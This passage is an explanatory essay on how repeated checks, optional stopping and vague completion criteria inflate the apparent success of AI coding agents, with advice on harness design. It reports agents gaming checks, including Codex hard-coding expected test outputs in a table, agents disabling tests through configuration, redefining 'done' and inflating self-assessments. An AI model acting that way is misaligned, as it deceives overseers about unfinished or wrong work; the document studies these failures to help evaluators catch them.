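Stopping at a high point also exaggerates the size of an effect. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, collected 91 trials that investigators had ended early because the treatment seemed to work. They matched these with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

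Bassler and colleagues compared the trials using relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower number means a larger benefit. For each question, they divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the relative risk in the others. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the relative risk in the other trials were 0.8, a 20% reduction, it would on average be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction. On 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

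The large gaps came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. An estimate based on few events varies widely, so it has to be very high to look convincing. A formal statistical stopping rule made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the number of events. Such a rule limits how often a useless treatment passes, but the trial still stops when the estimate is high enough to trigger the rule.

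The journal printed strong objections to the study, along with a reply, as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison sorts trials by their results. They likened this to moving patients who did well into the treatment group afterward, then finding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, averaged over every trial that uses it, and that early stopping has almost none by this standard. In their view, leaving the stopped trials out of a pooled estimate would bias it. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney found a poorly matched comparison in the data, between stopped trials of a drug given after breast cancer surgery and three other trials, two of which had treated cancer that had already spread.

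In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed to a second comparison, which measured the stopped trials against all trials on the question, including the stopped ones. The ratio was still 0.85. They conceded that neither comparison was perfect and suggested that the best estimate might lie between the two.

The critics are right that sorting by outcome would produce a ratio below 1 even if every investigator followed a sound procedure. But a doctor who reads a trial that was stopped early has only that trial's estimate, which is too high on average. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, who also objected, accepted this and recommended correcting the estimate instead of discouraging early stopping. Someone who receives an agent's accepted work is in the same position as the doctor, because they do not see the failed attempts.

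### The same work, checked again and again

In the migration, suppose the verifier is a second model that reads the converted code, and that its verdict on the same code varies from one reading to the next. The 20 billing scripts are still unconverted. On each reading, the reviewer overlooks this with probability v = 5%, its false acceptance rate. After every rejection the agent changes some comments and the harness asks for another review. The chance of at least one approval in k readings is

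1 − (1 − v)ᵏ

which is 40% for ten readings, 64% for twenty and 99% for ninety. Without a cap on readings, the harness always records success in the end, though the billing scripts never change.

Ten readings here produce twice the 19% error that ten looks produce in the drug trial. The reviewer's readings are independent, so each is a new chance to miss the fault, whereas each test in the trial reuses all the earlier patients and so gives a result similar to the last one. Rerunning a test that passes or fails at random because of a slow network has the same effect as repeating the reviewer's readings.

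### New candidates until one passes

More often, the agent changes the work between checks. Suppose each attempt produces a new candidate that is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability u and an incorrect one with probability v, and the harness keeps running attempts until the verifier accepts a candidate.

Each attempt yields an accepted right candidate with probability pu, an accepted wrong candidate with probability (1 − p)v, or a rejection with the remaining probability r. The harness accepts a wrong candidate on attempt j if it has rejected the previous j − 1 and the verifier then errs, which has probability rʲ⁻¹(1 − p)v. Adding this up over all j gives (1 − p)v / (1 − r), so

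wrong share of accepted work = (1 − p)v / ((1 − p)v + pu)

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this as part of a theorem about agents that retry each step until a verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts (u = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (v = 0.05). Then 11% of accepted attempts are wrong if the agent is right 30% of the time, and 72% are wrong if it is right 2% of the time. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 tasks of each kind.

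| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Recorded as success | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, one attempt | 285 | 35 | 32% | 11% |
| p = 0.3, unlimited attempts | 891 | 109 | 100% | 11% |
| p = 0.02, one attempt | 19 | 49 | 7% | 72% |
| p = 0.02, unlimited attempts | 279 | 721 | 100% | 72% |

Retrying helps, since at p = 0.3 it triples the number of tasks done correctly, but it makes the recorded success rate uninformative. With unlimited attempts the rate is 100% for both kinds of task, so a manager can't tell from it that one agent is mostly right and the other mostly wrong. After a single attempt, the rates would at least have differed, at 32% and 7%. By the theorem, the average number of attempts per accepted candidate also differs, at about 3 for p = 0.3 and about 15 for p = 0.02.

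A cap on attempts helps only if the harness reports failure when the attempts run out. Zhao and colleagues also analyze a harness that keeps the last candidate when the verifier has rejected them all. At p = 0.02 with ten attempts, that policy delivers wrong work on 86% of tasks, which is worse than retrying forever. If the harness reports failure instead, it delivers wrong work on 36% of tasks and reports 49% as undone.

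The errors also compound when a task has several stages that build on each other. If each of ten stages has an 11% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong 69% of the time.

When the agent is usually right, however, retrying is quite safe. At p = 0.99, only 0.05% of the answers that the same verifier accepts are wrong. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. When the model was given only what each step needed and a verifier accepted or rejected its answers, every step was right in all 70 chains. When it was given the full history and had no verifier, every step was right in 65. The verifier may not account for the whole gain, because the model was also given different context in the two setups.

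### Noise and blind spots

A false acceptance rate of 5% can mean that the verifier misses any given fault one time in twenty, or that 5% of wrong candidates contain a fault it never detects. The migration's test suite, for example, never detects certain faults in the billing scripts. The two kinds of verifier have the same error rate over a large sample of wrong work, but repetition affects them differently.

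| Chance that the verifier accepts something wrong | Verifier with random errors | Verifier with a fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| one wrong candidate, checked once | 5% | 5% |
| the same wrong candidate, checked up to ten times | 40% | 5% |
| up to ten different wrong candidates, checked once each | 40% | 40% |

Each time an agent rewrites its code, it has another chance to produce a wrong version that the tests fail to catch, and the harness stops as soon as one passes. Rerunning the tests on unchanged code doesn't add to this risk if they always give the same result.

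The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers this difference by letting each candidate have its own acceptance rate. Let U be the rate for a right candidate and V the rate for a wrong one, both varying from candidate to candidate. If the harness requires t passes out of t checks, the wrong share becomes

(1 − p)E[Vᵗ] / ((1 − p)E[Vᵗ] + pE[Uᵗ])

where E denotes the average over candidates. With one check, only the average of V matters, so both verifiers leave the same 11% or 72%. With two checks they separate. If every wrong candidate has V = 0.05, then E[V²] = 0.0025, and the wrong share at p = 0.3 falls from 11% to 0.6%. If V is 1 for one wrong candidate in twenty and 0 for the others, E[V²] is still 0.05. The wrong share then stays at 11%, and in fact rises by half a percentage point, because the additional check rejects some right candidates and none of the wrong ones that had passed before.

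A developer can therefore rerun the verifier on work it has accepted to learn what kind of errors it makes. If the verdict sometimes changes, at least part of the error is random, and more checks may reduce it. If the verdict never changes, the remaining errors are in the verifier's blind spots, and only a different check can find them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent that tested only a toy model could have repeated its test indefinitely without discovering the missing package.

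These calculations treat candidates as independent draws, but real agents use the error messages from failed tests to revise their code. That should produce correct work faster when the tests cover the whole task. When the tests cover only part of it, the agent also tends to end up with code whose remaining faults are ones the tests don't detect. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

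### What stopping cannot change

A well-known theorem can seem to contradict all of this. In a fair game, the next round neither gains nor loses on average, given everything that has happened so far. If Mₜ is a player's total after round t and Hₜ is the record up to that point, this means E[Mₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] = Mₜ. The optional stopping theorem concerns a player who leaves at a time T chosen by a stopping rule, and it establishes that

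E[M_T] = E[M₀]

so no way of choosing when to leave can make a fair game profitable on average. The theorem has conditions. It holds if T can't exceed some fixed number of rounds. It also holds if T is certain to be finite and the total stays within fixed limits until then, or if T has a finite average and no single round can change the total by more than a fixed amount.

A gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the bet after every loss, and leaves after the first win or after ten rounds. The gambler finishes 1 ahead on 1,023 evenings out of 1,024 and loses 1,023 on the other. The average gain is zero, as the theorem requires, but someone who counts only how often the gambler leaves ahead will report a 99.9% success rate at a fair game. With unlimited time and credit, the rate would be 100% and the average gain would be 1. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because the bets and debts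 have no limit and none of its conditions holds.

Optional stopping inflates results in the same way when an evaluator reports that a score crossed a threshold. In the drug trial, if the drug does nothing, the sum Sₙ is a fair game, so with a cap on patients it averages zero at the time of stopping, but the researcher reports whether the statistic ever passed 1.96. Reporting a best score has a similar effect. If an agent's benchmark scores across runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs averages about 3 points above the agent's true mean.

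An evaluator can also overstate an agent's success by averaging the pass rates of runs that stop at the first pass. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give an example that can be applied to agents. Suppose an agent passes half of its attempts, and each run stops after a pass or after two attempts. Half of the runs consist of a single pass, a rate of 100%. A quarter consist of a failure and then a pass, a rate of 50%, and a quarter consist of two failures. The average of these rates is 62.5%, above the true 50%, because the short runs all passed and count as much as the longer ones. Dividing all passes by all attempts gives the correct rate despite the stopping rule, since the agent averages 0.75 passes and 1.5 attempts per run.

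Some thresholds remain safe no matter how often one looks. If a fair game's total can never go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) uses this fact to show which tests keep their error rate under optional stopping. The same fact is the basis of e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever one stops.

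### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians think a stopping rule should have no bearing on what the data show. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data, and updates it using the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The likelihood principle holds that everything an experiment shows about an unknown quantity θ is in the likelihood. Berger and Wolpert derive from it that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. If an experiment stops after n independent observations, the probability of the full record is

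(1 if the rule stops here, otherwise 0) × f(x₁|θ) × f(x₂|θ) × … × f(xₙ|θ)

The first factor depends only on the data and equals 1 for the record that occurred, whatever θ is. Two researchers who obtained the same data under different stopping rules therefore have the same likelihood and should draw the same conclusion.

Berger and Wolpert illustrate the alternative with a scientist whose 100 observations average two standard errors from zero, enough for significance at the 5% level. A careful classical statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist says he would have taken 100 more observations. Testing twice raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors, so the result isn't significant after all. The scientist collects another 100 observations, and the average of all 200 is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which would have been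 significant without the first test. If the scientist would have continued again after a grant renewal, whether the result is significant can depend on the funder's decision. It seems odd that plans never carried out should change what the measurements show.

Critics of the principle accept part of this but draw a different conclusion. According to *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), the true significance level is the probability of finding a nominally significant result at any look up to and including the one where the trial stops. On this account, the error builds up with the looks already taken, so it needn't depend on a grant. But a researcher who took ten looks must report an error rate of 19%, because a method that so often finds an effect where none exists is hardly a test for one.

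For retries with new candidates, the Bayesian side is right that the stopping rule doesn't affect how likely an accepted candidate is to be wrong. The formula for the wrong share doesn't contain j. Given p, u and v, a candidate accepted on the fortieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first, because the 39 rejections concerned other candidates. Zhao and colleagues prove this independence as a step towards their theorem. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds that a candidate is right are p/(1 − p), and one pass multiplies them by u/v, which is 19 for this verifier.

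A Bayesian who sees the whole record isn't misled by repeated checks of the same work either. Suppose the code was equally likely to be right or wrong before the checks, and the reviewer with random errors rejected it nine times and then approved it. Each rejection divides the odds that the code is right by 19 and the approval multiplies them by 19, so even after the approval the odds are only about 1 to 17 billion.

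The hardest case for the Bayesian is a researcher who samples until the mean is K standard errors from zero. As the argument about z₁₀₀ₙ showed, this always succeeds eventually, even if the true value is zero. If K is above 1.96, a Bayesian who started with a flat prior, which treats all values alike, will then always report a 95% interval that excludes zero. Berger and Wolpert reply that this result depends on a prior that gives zero no special plausibility. If the reader thinks zero is a real possibility, perhaps because the researcher chose such a strange rule, the prior should reflect that. By their formula, if zero has a prior probability of one half and the other half is spread normally with variance 10, a mean three standard errors from zero after 10,000 observations leaves a 78% probability that the true value is zero. The prior protects the Bayesian only if it describes the situation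 well.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

An evaluator of agents rarely knows p for each task. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.02. The average p is 0.16, for which the formula gives a wrong share of 22%, and that is correct after one attempt. With unlimited retries, every task ends with accepted work, so the wrong share is the average of the two groups' shares, 11% and 72%, which is 41%.

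The share of accepted work that is wrong rises because the easier tasks pass the check first. A task still open after nine rejections is probably hard, and accepted work on hard tasks is mostly wrong.

| Attempt on which the verifier accepts | Wrong share of the work accepted then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 71% |

The number of attempts is now evidence about the work, though it would be irrelevant if p were known. This is consistent with the likelihood principle, because the rejected attempts are part of the data and a Bayesian with a good prior over difficulty would use them to arrive at the figures in the table. The mistake is applying one average p to every task, which is probably a problem with real agents too. Zhao and colleagues sampled GPT-6 Astra repeatedly at different points in a chain of calculations and found that its error rate varied sharply between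 points. They concluded that a single pooled rate did not describe the data.

de Heide and Grünwald found the same weakness in the statistical methods that Bayesians use in practice. They were answering Jeffrey Rouder, who had run 40,000 simulated experiments, each of which stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. The odds kept their meaning despite the early stopping: among experiments that ended with given odds for one hypothesis, that hypothesis was true in the corresponding proportion. But Rouder had drawn the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used.

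de Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect at one reasonable size, a fertilizer that makes wheat grow to 1.3 metres on average instead of 1 metre, and kept a standard default prior for the analysis. With a fixed number of observations, the reported odds were slightly off. With early stopping they were much too high on average. Researchers choose such priors for convenience, and few would defend them as descriptions of the world. Applied to corn that normally reaches 2 metres, this one would give a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertilizer adds at least 6 metres.

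In the mixed tasks, the average p gave the right answer for one attempt but not for many. Similarly, an imperfect prior may do little harm with a fixed plan but a great deal with optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald accept that someone who truly believes a prior can ignore the stopping rule, and they propose betting as a test of belief. They asked several Bayesians who were willing to use a default prior whether they would also bet according to it, and most said no. An evaluator could apply the same test to an assumed p before relying on it for work that took 20 attempts.

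### Failed checks left out of the report

The Bayesian argument assumes that the reader has the whole record, but a completion report often contains only the last result. In the migration example, the code has even odds of being right before review, and the reviewer's errors are random. If the agent truthfully writes, "The review passed," what the reader should conclude depends on whether earlier reviews failed.

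| What the reader knows | Probability that the work is right |
|---|---|
| the reviewer read it once and approved | 95% |
| the reviewer approved it at least once in up to ten readings | 71% |
| the harness repeated the review until it passed, without a cap | 50% |
| the reviewer rejected it nine times, then approved | almost 0% |

In the second row, correct code is almost certain to get at least one approval in ten readings and incorrect code gets one 40% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by only 2.5. In the third row, both are certain to pass eventually, so the report of a pass carries no information about whether the code is correct. The likelihood principle still holds in these two rows, but the reader now knows only that the code passed at some point, and the probability of that depends on the stopping rule. A reader who assumes there was a single review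 will be 95% confident that the code is correct in all four cases.

Leaving out rejections also misleads readers when each attempt is a new candidate, if the difficulty of the task is unknown. In the mixed group, a success reported on the twentieth attempt is wrong 71% of the time, but readers can't distinguish it from any other success unless the report gives the number of attempts. An agent's log should therefore record every check, including failures, and the version of the work that each check examined. Nine rejections are evidence against the current code only if that same code was rejected each time. If the checks rejected earlier versions, they are evidence only about the difficulty of the task.

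### An agent that knows more than the reader

Even a complete log of checks may not be enough if the agent decides to stop because of something the log doesn't contain. Berger and Wolpert allow researchers to stop for any reason that, given the data, doesn't depend on the unknown quantity θ. Having a dinner date qualifies, and so does reaching a limit of 5,000 turns. If the decision does depend on θ given the data, the stopping is informative, and the stopping factor in the likelihood doesn't cancel because it varies with θ.

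Suppose the migration agent's tests pass at turn 300. If the agent has noticed that the billing scripts can't be converted but hasn't written this down, it stops there 90% of the time. If the migration is complete, it stops there 30% of the time and otherwise goes on to tidy the code. The logs up to turn 300 are identical in both cases, but stopping triples the odds that the work is unfinished. A reader who had put that probability at 20% should therefore raise it to 43%, and will underestimate it if they ignore the stop.

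Private knowledge can also make the agent's decision to stop evidence that the work is right, as when the agent stops because the work passed a careful check outside the logged tools. A Bayesian can include either possibility in the calculation, but needs to know how often the agent stops in each situation, which can't be determined from the final check or the number of attempts. The evaluator would have to estimate it by independently examining finished runs in which the logged checks looked the same, comparing those where the agent stopped with those where it went on.

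## Writing the completion criteria before the run

The arithmetic of repeated checks depends on "done" meaning the same thing at every check. An agent that may redefine "done" during the run doesn't need to pass a check by luck. If it chooses the completion criteria after seeing the state of the code base, it can always choose criteria that the code base already meets. On Sunday, the migration agent could decide that "all the files" meant all the files with tests, and then count its 280 conversions as a complete success.

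An agent can report unfinished work as complete without being dishonest, because a vague instruction has several reasonable readings and the work may satisfy one of them. If there were ten readings, and unfinished work had an independent 10% chance of satisfying each, it would satisfy at least one about 65% of the time. Real readings overlap, which lowers the figure, but an engineer who sees "complete" still can't tell which reading the agent used. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to long jobs with the coding agent Codex, therefore advises settling what "done" means before the agent starts.

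### What a criterion contains

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command that sets a completion condition for Claude Code. After each turn, a second model judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic recommends one measurable end state, such as an empty issue queue, and a stated check, such as "npm test exits 0" (the test command finishes without an error). The condition should also name anything that must not change, as in "no other test file is modified". The second model can't open files or run commands, so the agent's own output has to demonstrate the result. A condition such as "the bills are correct" is therefore insufficient unless it also requires the agent to run a comparison and print what it found.

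A check must specify more than a command if two people are to get the same answer from it. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of agents that build the visible part of web applications, divides 100 assignments into 2,596 small criteria. Each criterion specifies preconditions, actions, expected observations and the evidence that counts. For a billing script, the precondition could be a copy of March's data, the action a run of the converted script, and the expected observation the same bills the company sent in March. The evidence would be the output of a comparison program, not the agent's description of it.

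Constraints rule out unacceptable ways of reaching the end state. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on migrating software projects from Java 8 to Java 17. A migrated project has to build and pass its tests, but the benchmark also compares the names of the tests before and after migration and counts how many actually run. The count catches an agent that leaves the test code in place but disables it in a configuration file. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives "must not modify the ledger module" as another constraint that a program can enforce.

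Completion criteria don't protect a preference that the user never states. Tyler Schultz, a programmer, had Codex convert Python code to Rust with the existing tests as the stopping condition, but did not clearly describe how to organize the new code. After seven or eight hours, the agent had produced a single file of nearly 30,000 lines.

The scope sets out which files and which period the task covers. A rule such as "every file that uses the old library", with a list of the files that meet it on Friday, is safer than a fixed number of files, because the right number may be unknown at the start. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a program of 717,725 lines. The agent's first specification covered 110 files. Repeatedly comparing it with the code raised the number to 160 before the agent implemented anything, and the finished change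 touched 189. The scope for the bills also needs a period, since a script that handles March correctly may fail in a month with annual fees.

Two simple tests can expose weak criteria before the run. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing the visible behavior of what they build, because differences reveal ambiguity. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits has Codex draft a goal, look for lazy ways to satisfy it, and revise the criteria to exclude them. The company's engineers also noticed that Codex tended not to read a whole code base even when told to, so they built a tool that tracks which lines it has read, which made "read everything" a criterion they could check.

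### End states other than success

An agent that can't succeed needs a truthful way to stop. Claude Code's goal command has three verdicts: met, not yet met and impossible. To limit the length of a run, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. But "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is literally true after 20 turns even if tests fail, so Claude Code will record the timeout as a success unless the second model interprets the clause more sensibly. Codex avoids this by having separate statuses for a goal achieved, a goal blocked by something external and an exhausted budget, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026).

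A long task needs at least four end states, each with its own evidence.

| End state | When it applies | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Done | every criterion holds | the result of every check |
| Partly done | the agent can't continue without a decision or permission from someone else | the finished and unfinished items, and the question to answer |
| Impossible | no permitted action can satisfy some criterion | the criterion and a demonstration of the obstacle |
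| Out of budget | the run reaches a limit first | the harness's own check of each item, since the agent may not have had time to report |

The criteria should also specify whether unfinished work may stay in place. When Abenhaïm asked the agent to carry out the specification, it made no changes at first, because the specification required the whole change at once and half a migration would have left the code inconsistent. It proposed ten steps, and Abenhaïm settled on three. For the database migration, an engineer might accept 280 of the 300 files converted if both libraries can run side by side, but otherwise want all or none converted.

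### Feature lists

Writing criteria by hand is impractical for a job with hundreds of parts. In *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, Anthropic had a first agent expand the user's short request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries. Each entry had a description, the steps of a test and a field named "passes", which the first agent set to false. One entry required the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation, and the last of its five test steps was to check that the conversation appeared in the sidebar.

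Anthropic introduced the list partly to stop later agents from declaring a half-built project done. If every item starts as failing, a forgotten item stays marked as failing. The migration's 20 billing entries would still be marked "false" on Sunday. This only works for items the first agent lists, so a person should compare the list with the original request before work begins.

Later agents must also leave the list intact. According to ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, they may change only the "passes" field and may not delete or edit tests, but an agent can disobey this instruction. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured text format, because models overwrite it less often, though the format doesn't prevent destructive edits (AI Engineer, 2026). A harness can prevent them by rejecting any edit that changes more than the "passes" field.

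### Sprint contracts

In Anthropic's later harness for building whole applications, two agents agreed on the criteria for one stage, or sprint, at a time. A planning agent first turned a request of one to four sentences into a broad specification. Before each sprint, the working agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The judging agent reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The working agent wrote no code for the sprint until then. The contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making tool.

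This arrangement postpones the details until they are needed. Anthropic kept the first specification general because a mistaken technical detail could have spread to everything built afterward. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only its game responded to the controls. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the contracts, because each setup ran only once and the harness also had a planner and a separate judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the sprints but kept the planner, because without it the working agent built an application with fewer features. The case for writing a specification at the start is therefore stronger than the case for negotiating every stage.

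Neither agent negotiating the criteria is the customer, so if the planner leaves out billing, the two can agree on 27 sensible criteria that don't cover it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a separate agent writes the tests from the requirements before any game exists. This prevents the working agent from bargaining for easier tests, but the tests will still miss anything the requirements leave out.

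### Passing tests and usable work

An agent's code can pass every test while the task is still unfinished. Software teams may still be tempted to define done as passing the tests, because they usually have tests before they have written criteria. In *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, all 48 implementations passed every valid test for their tasks, but one had stopped after the server part, omitted the planned web and mobile changes, and failed an automatic check for type errors.

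In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared automatic with human grading on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests that those developers had written. It passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR then examined 15 submissions by hand and found none that the projects could add to their main code without more work.

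Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't correctly implement the core function. METR estimated that a submission that passed would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time the original work took. Four submissions are too few to establish how often passing work is fit to merge. If half of it were, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable work about 6% of the time.

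METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68% to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

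These agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. Some rejections concerned style or project standards, which a team can write down and partly check with a program. In other cases the patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem, so the tests were too weak. A person still has to judge readability, but "a maintainer approves it" is not a precise end state, because maintainers reject a third of the work their own projects once accepted.

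### Which checks the agent may see

An agent that can run the checks can find and correct its mistakes, but it can also fit the work to the checks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, and the gap was

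Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each kind of query separately and could not combine them. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size predicted the gap only loosely.

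In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked candidates only by their results on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

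*SpecBench* labels the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the hidden tests are also harder, so a limited program written in good faith would show a gap too. Either way, the visible tests make the work look better than it is. Showing the agents tests of combined features didn't reliably help. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. These mixed results are a good reason to hold some checks back.

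The hidden tests in *SpecBench* add no requirements to the specification. When hidden tests do add requirements, they reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in a widely used coding benchmark, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that were not in the description. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered functionality missing from the description. These shares don't apply to the other tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently, but the audited tasks with flaws of any kind make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

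An agent can't work toward a requirement it was never given. Liu and colleagues told their basic migration agent to make the build and tests pass under Java 17, after which it could stop. It met the minimal criteria on 71.67% of 300 projects. It met the full criteria, which also required current versions of all the outside packages a project uses, on only 46 projects (15%). Agents designed for the full criteria met them on 53.33%. Some also had a tool for looking up versions, or a program that upgraded the packages first, so the instruction may not account for the whole gain.

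The agent should therefore know every requirement, and only some of the test cases should remain hidden. Keeping them hidden takes care. METR had to exclude runs in which the agent found the human solution online, and OpenAI found that leading models had memorized solutions during training. Feedback can also reveal a test. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) bases its feedback only on failures of checks that the user can see. An engineer who tells an agent why it failed a hidden check has revealed that check and needs to replace it.

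### Changing the criteria during a run

Criteria written on Friday can turn out to be wrong. For example, the new library might round amounts differently, so that some bills differ by a cent whatever the agent does. Current tools make the criteria easy to change. OpenAI's *Prompting* says users can adjust the constraints after a goal has started, and in Claude Code a new goal replaces the old one. Schultz made good use of this freedom when he stopped the conversion, reorganized the code and resumed with clearer constraints.

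A workable rule is that the agent may propose an amendment to the criteria, but only the person who set the task, or someone they named before the run, may approve it. A judging agent should not approve amendments, because by the middle of the run both agents know which criteria the work fails, which they could not know before the sprint. The old criteria stay in force until the change is approved. If the agent can't continue without an answer, the run ends as partly done.

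When the completion criteria change, the log should record the old and new text, the reason, the time, who approved the change and the results of all checks at that moment. Each version of the criteria needs a number, and the completion claim should include the number of the version it refers to. After each change, the harness runs every check again, because work that met version 1 may fail version 2.

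If an amendment only makes the completion criteria stricter, any work that meets the new criteria also meets the old ones. If it accepts any outcome that the original criteria rejected, the task may count as done only because of the amendment, so the final report should give the result under both versions.

### The migration instruction, rewritten

The engineer's request on Friday could have contained these criteria.

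| Requirement | Check | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| No file uses the old library. The scope is the 300 files on Friday's list and any others the agent finds. | A search for the library's name finds nothing, and the software runs on a machine without it. | yes |
| All existing tests still run and pass. | A program compares the names, number and results of the tests with Friday's. | yes |
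| For every month, the billing scripts produce the bills the company sent, to the cent. | A program runs the scripts on copies of past data and compares every line. | March only; two other months stay hidden |
| The database structure, live data and existing test files do not change. | The harness blocks edits to them, and the agent has no access to live data. | yes |
| New code follows the project's written standards. | Formatting and type checks pass, and the engineer reads 15 files chosen at random after the run. | the automatic checks only |

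The run ends with the status "out of budget" at 6 p.m. on Sunday or after $2,000 is spent, whichever comes first. It ends as "partly done" if, for example, nobody grants access to the billing directory. The status "impossible" requires a short program that demonstrates what the new library can't do. The engineer approves changes to the criteria, but only the accountant may change the billing requirement.

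With 280 files converted, the first check would find the old library in the other 20, and "all tests pass" would no longer be enough to close the task. Writing the criteria in advance takes work, mainly on the program that compares bills, which has to exist before the agent starts. The criteria also cover only what somebody thought to include. The table has no check for speed, so a migration that makes the monthly billing take all night would still count as done.

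## Choosing who may close the task

The rewritten criteria define "done" for the migration, but on Sunday evening someone or something still has to decide whether the migration meets them. If the agent decides, the criteria protect the company only as far as the agent applies them correctly. The decision could instead go to a second model, a fixed program, the accountant who needs the bills, or the engineer who is responsible for the code.

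A checker's error rate is a poor guide to this choice, because the agent has already removed the faults it was able to notice. It also matters whether the checker tends to miss the same faults as the agent. Suppose the code starts with 100 faults, 50 easy for the agent to notice and 50 hard. The agent catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which leaves 5 easy and 45 hard. A second copy of the same model, with the same catch rates, then finds 9 of these 50 and leaves 41. A different kind of check, which catches 10% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones, finds 41 and leaves 9. Either checker would have caught 50 of the original 100 faults.

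### The working agent

The agent has more information than any other candidate. It has read the files and the test output, and it may have noticed problems that it never wrote down. Asking it takes almost no extra work. But it brings its own errors to the check, so if it misread "all the files" on Friday, it will probably misread it the same way on Sunday. Anthropic also found that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

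OpenAI nevertheless leaves the decision with the working agent. In Codex's goal mode, the text of the goal serves as the completion criteria, and OpenAI says the agent stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". Daniel Vaughan describes an audit that the agent must carry out before it may call the tool that marks the goal complete. The agent turns the goal into concrete deliverables and makes a checklist that matches each requirement to evidence. It may not treat passing tests as proof if the goal requires more than the tests cover.

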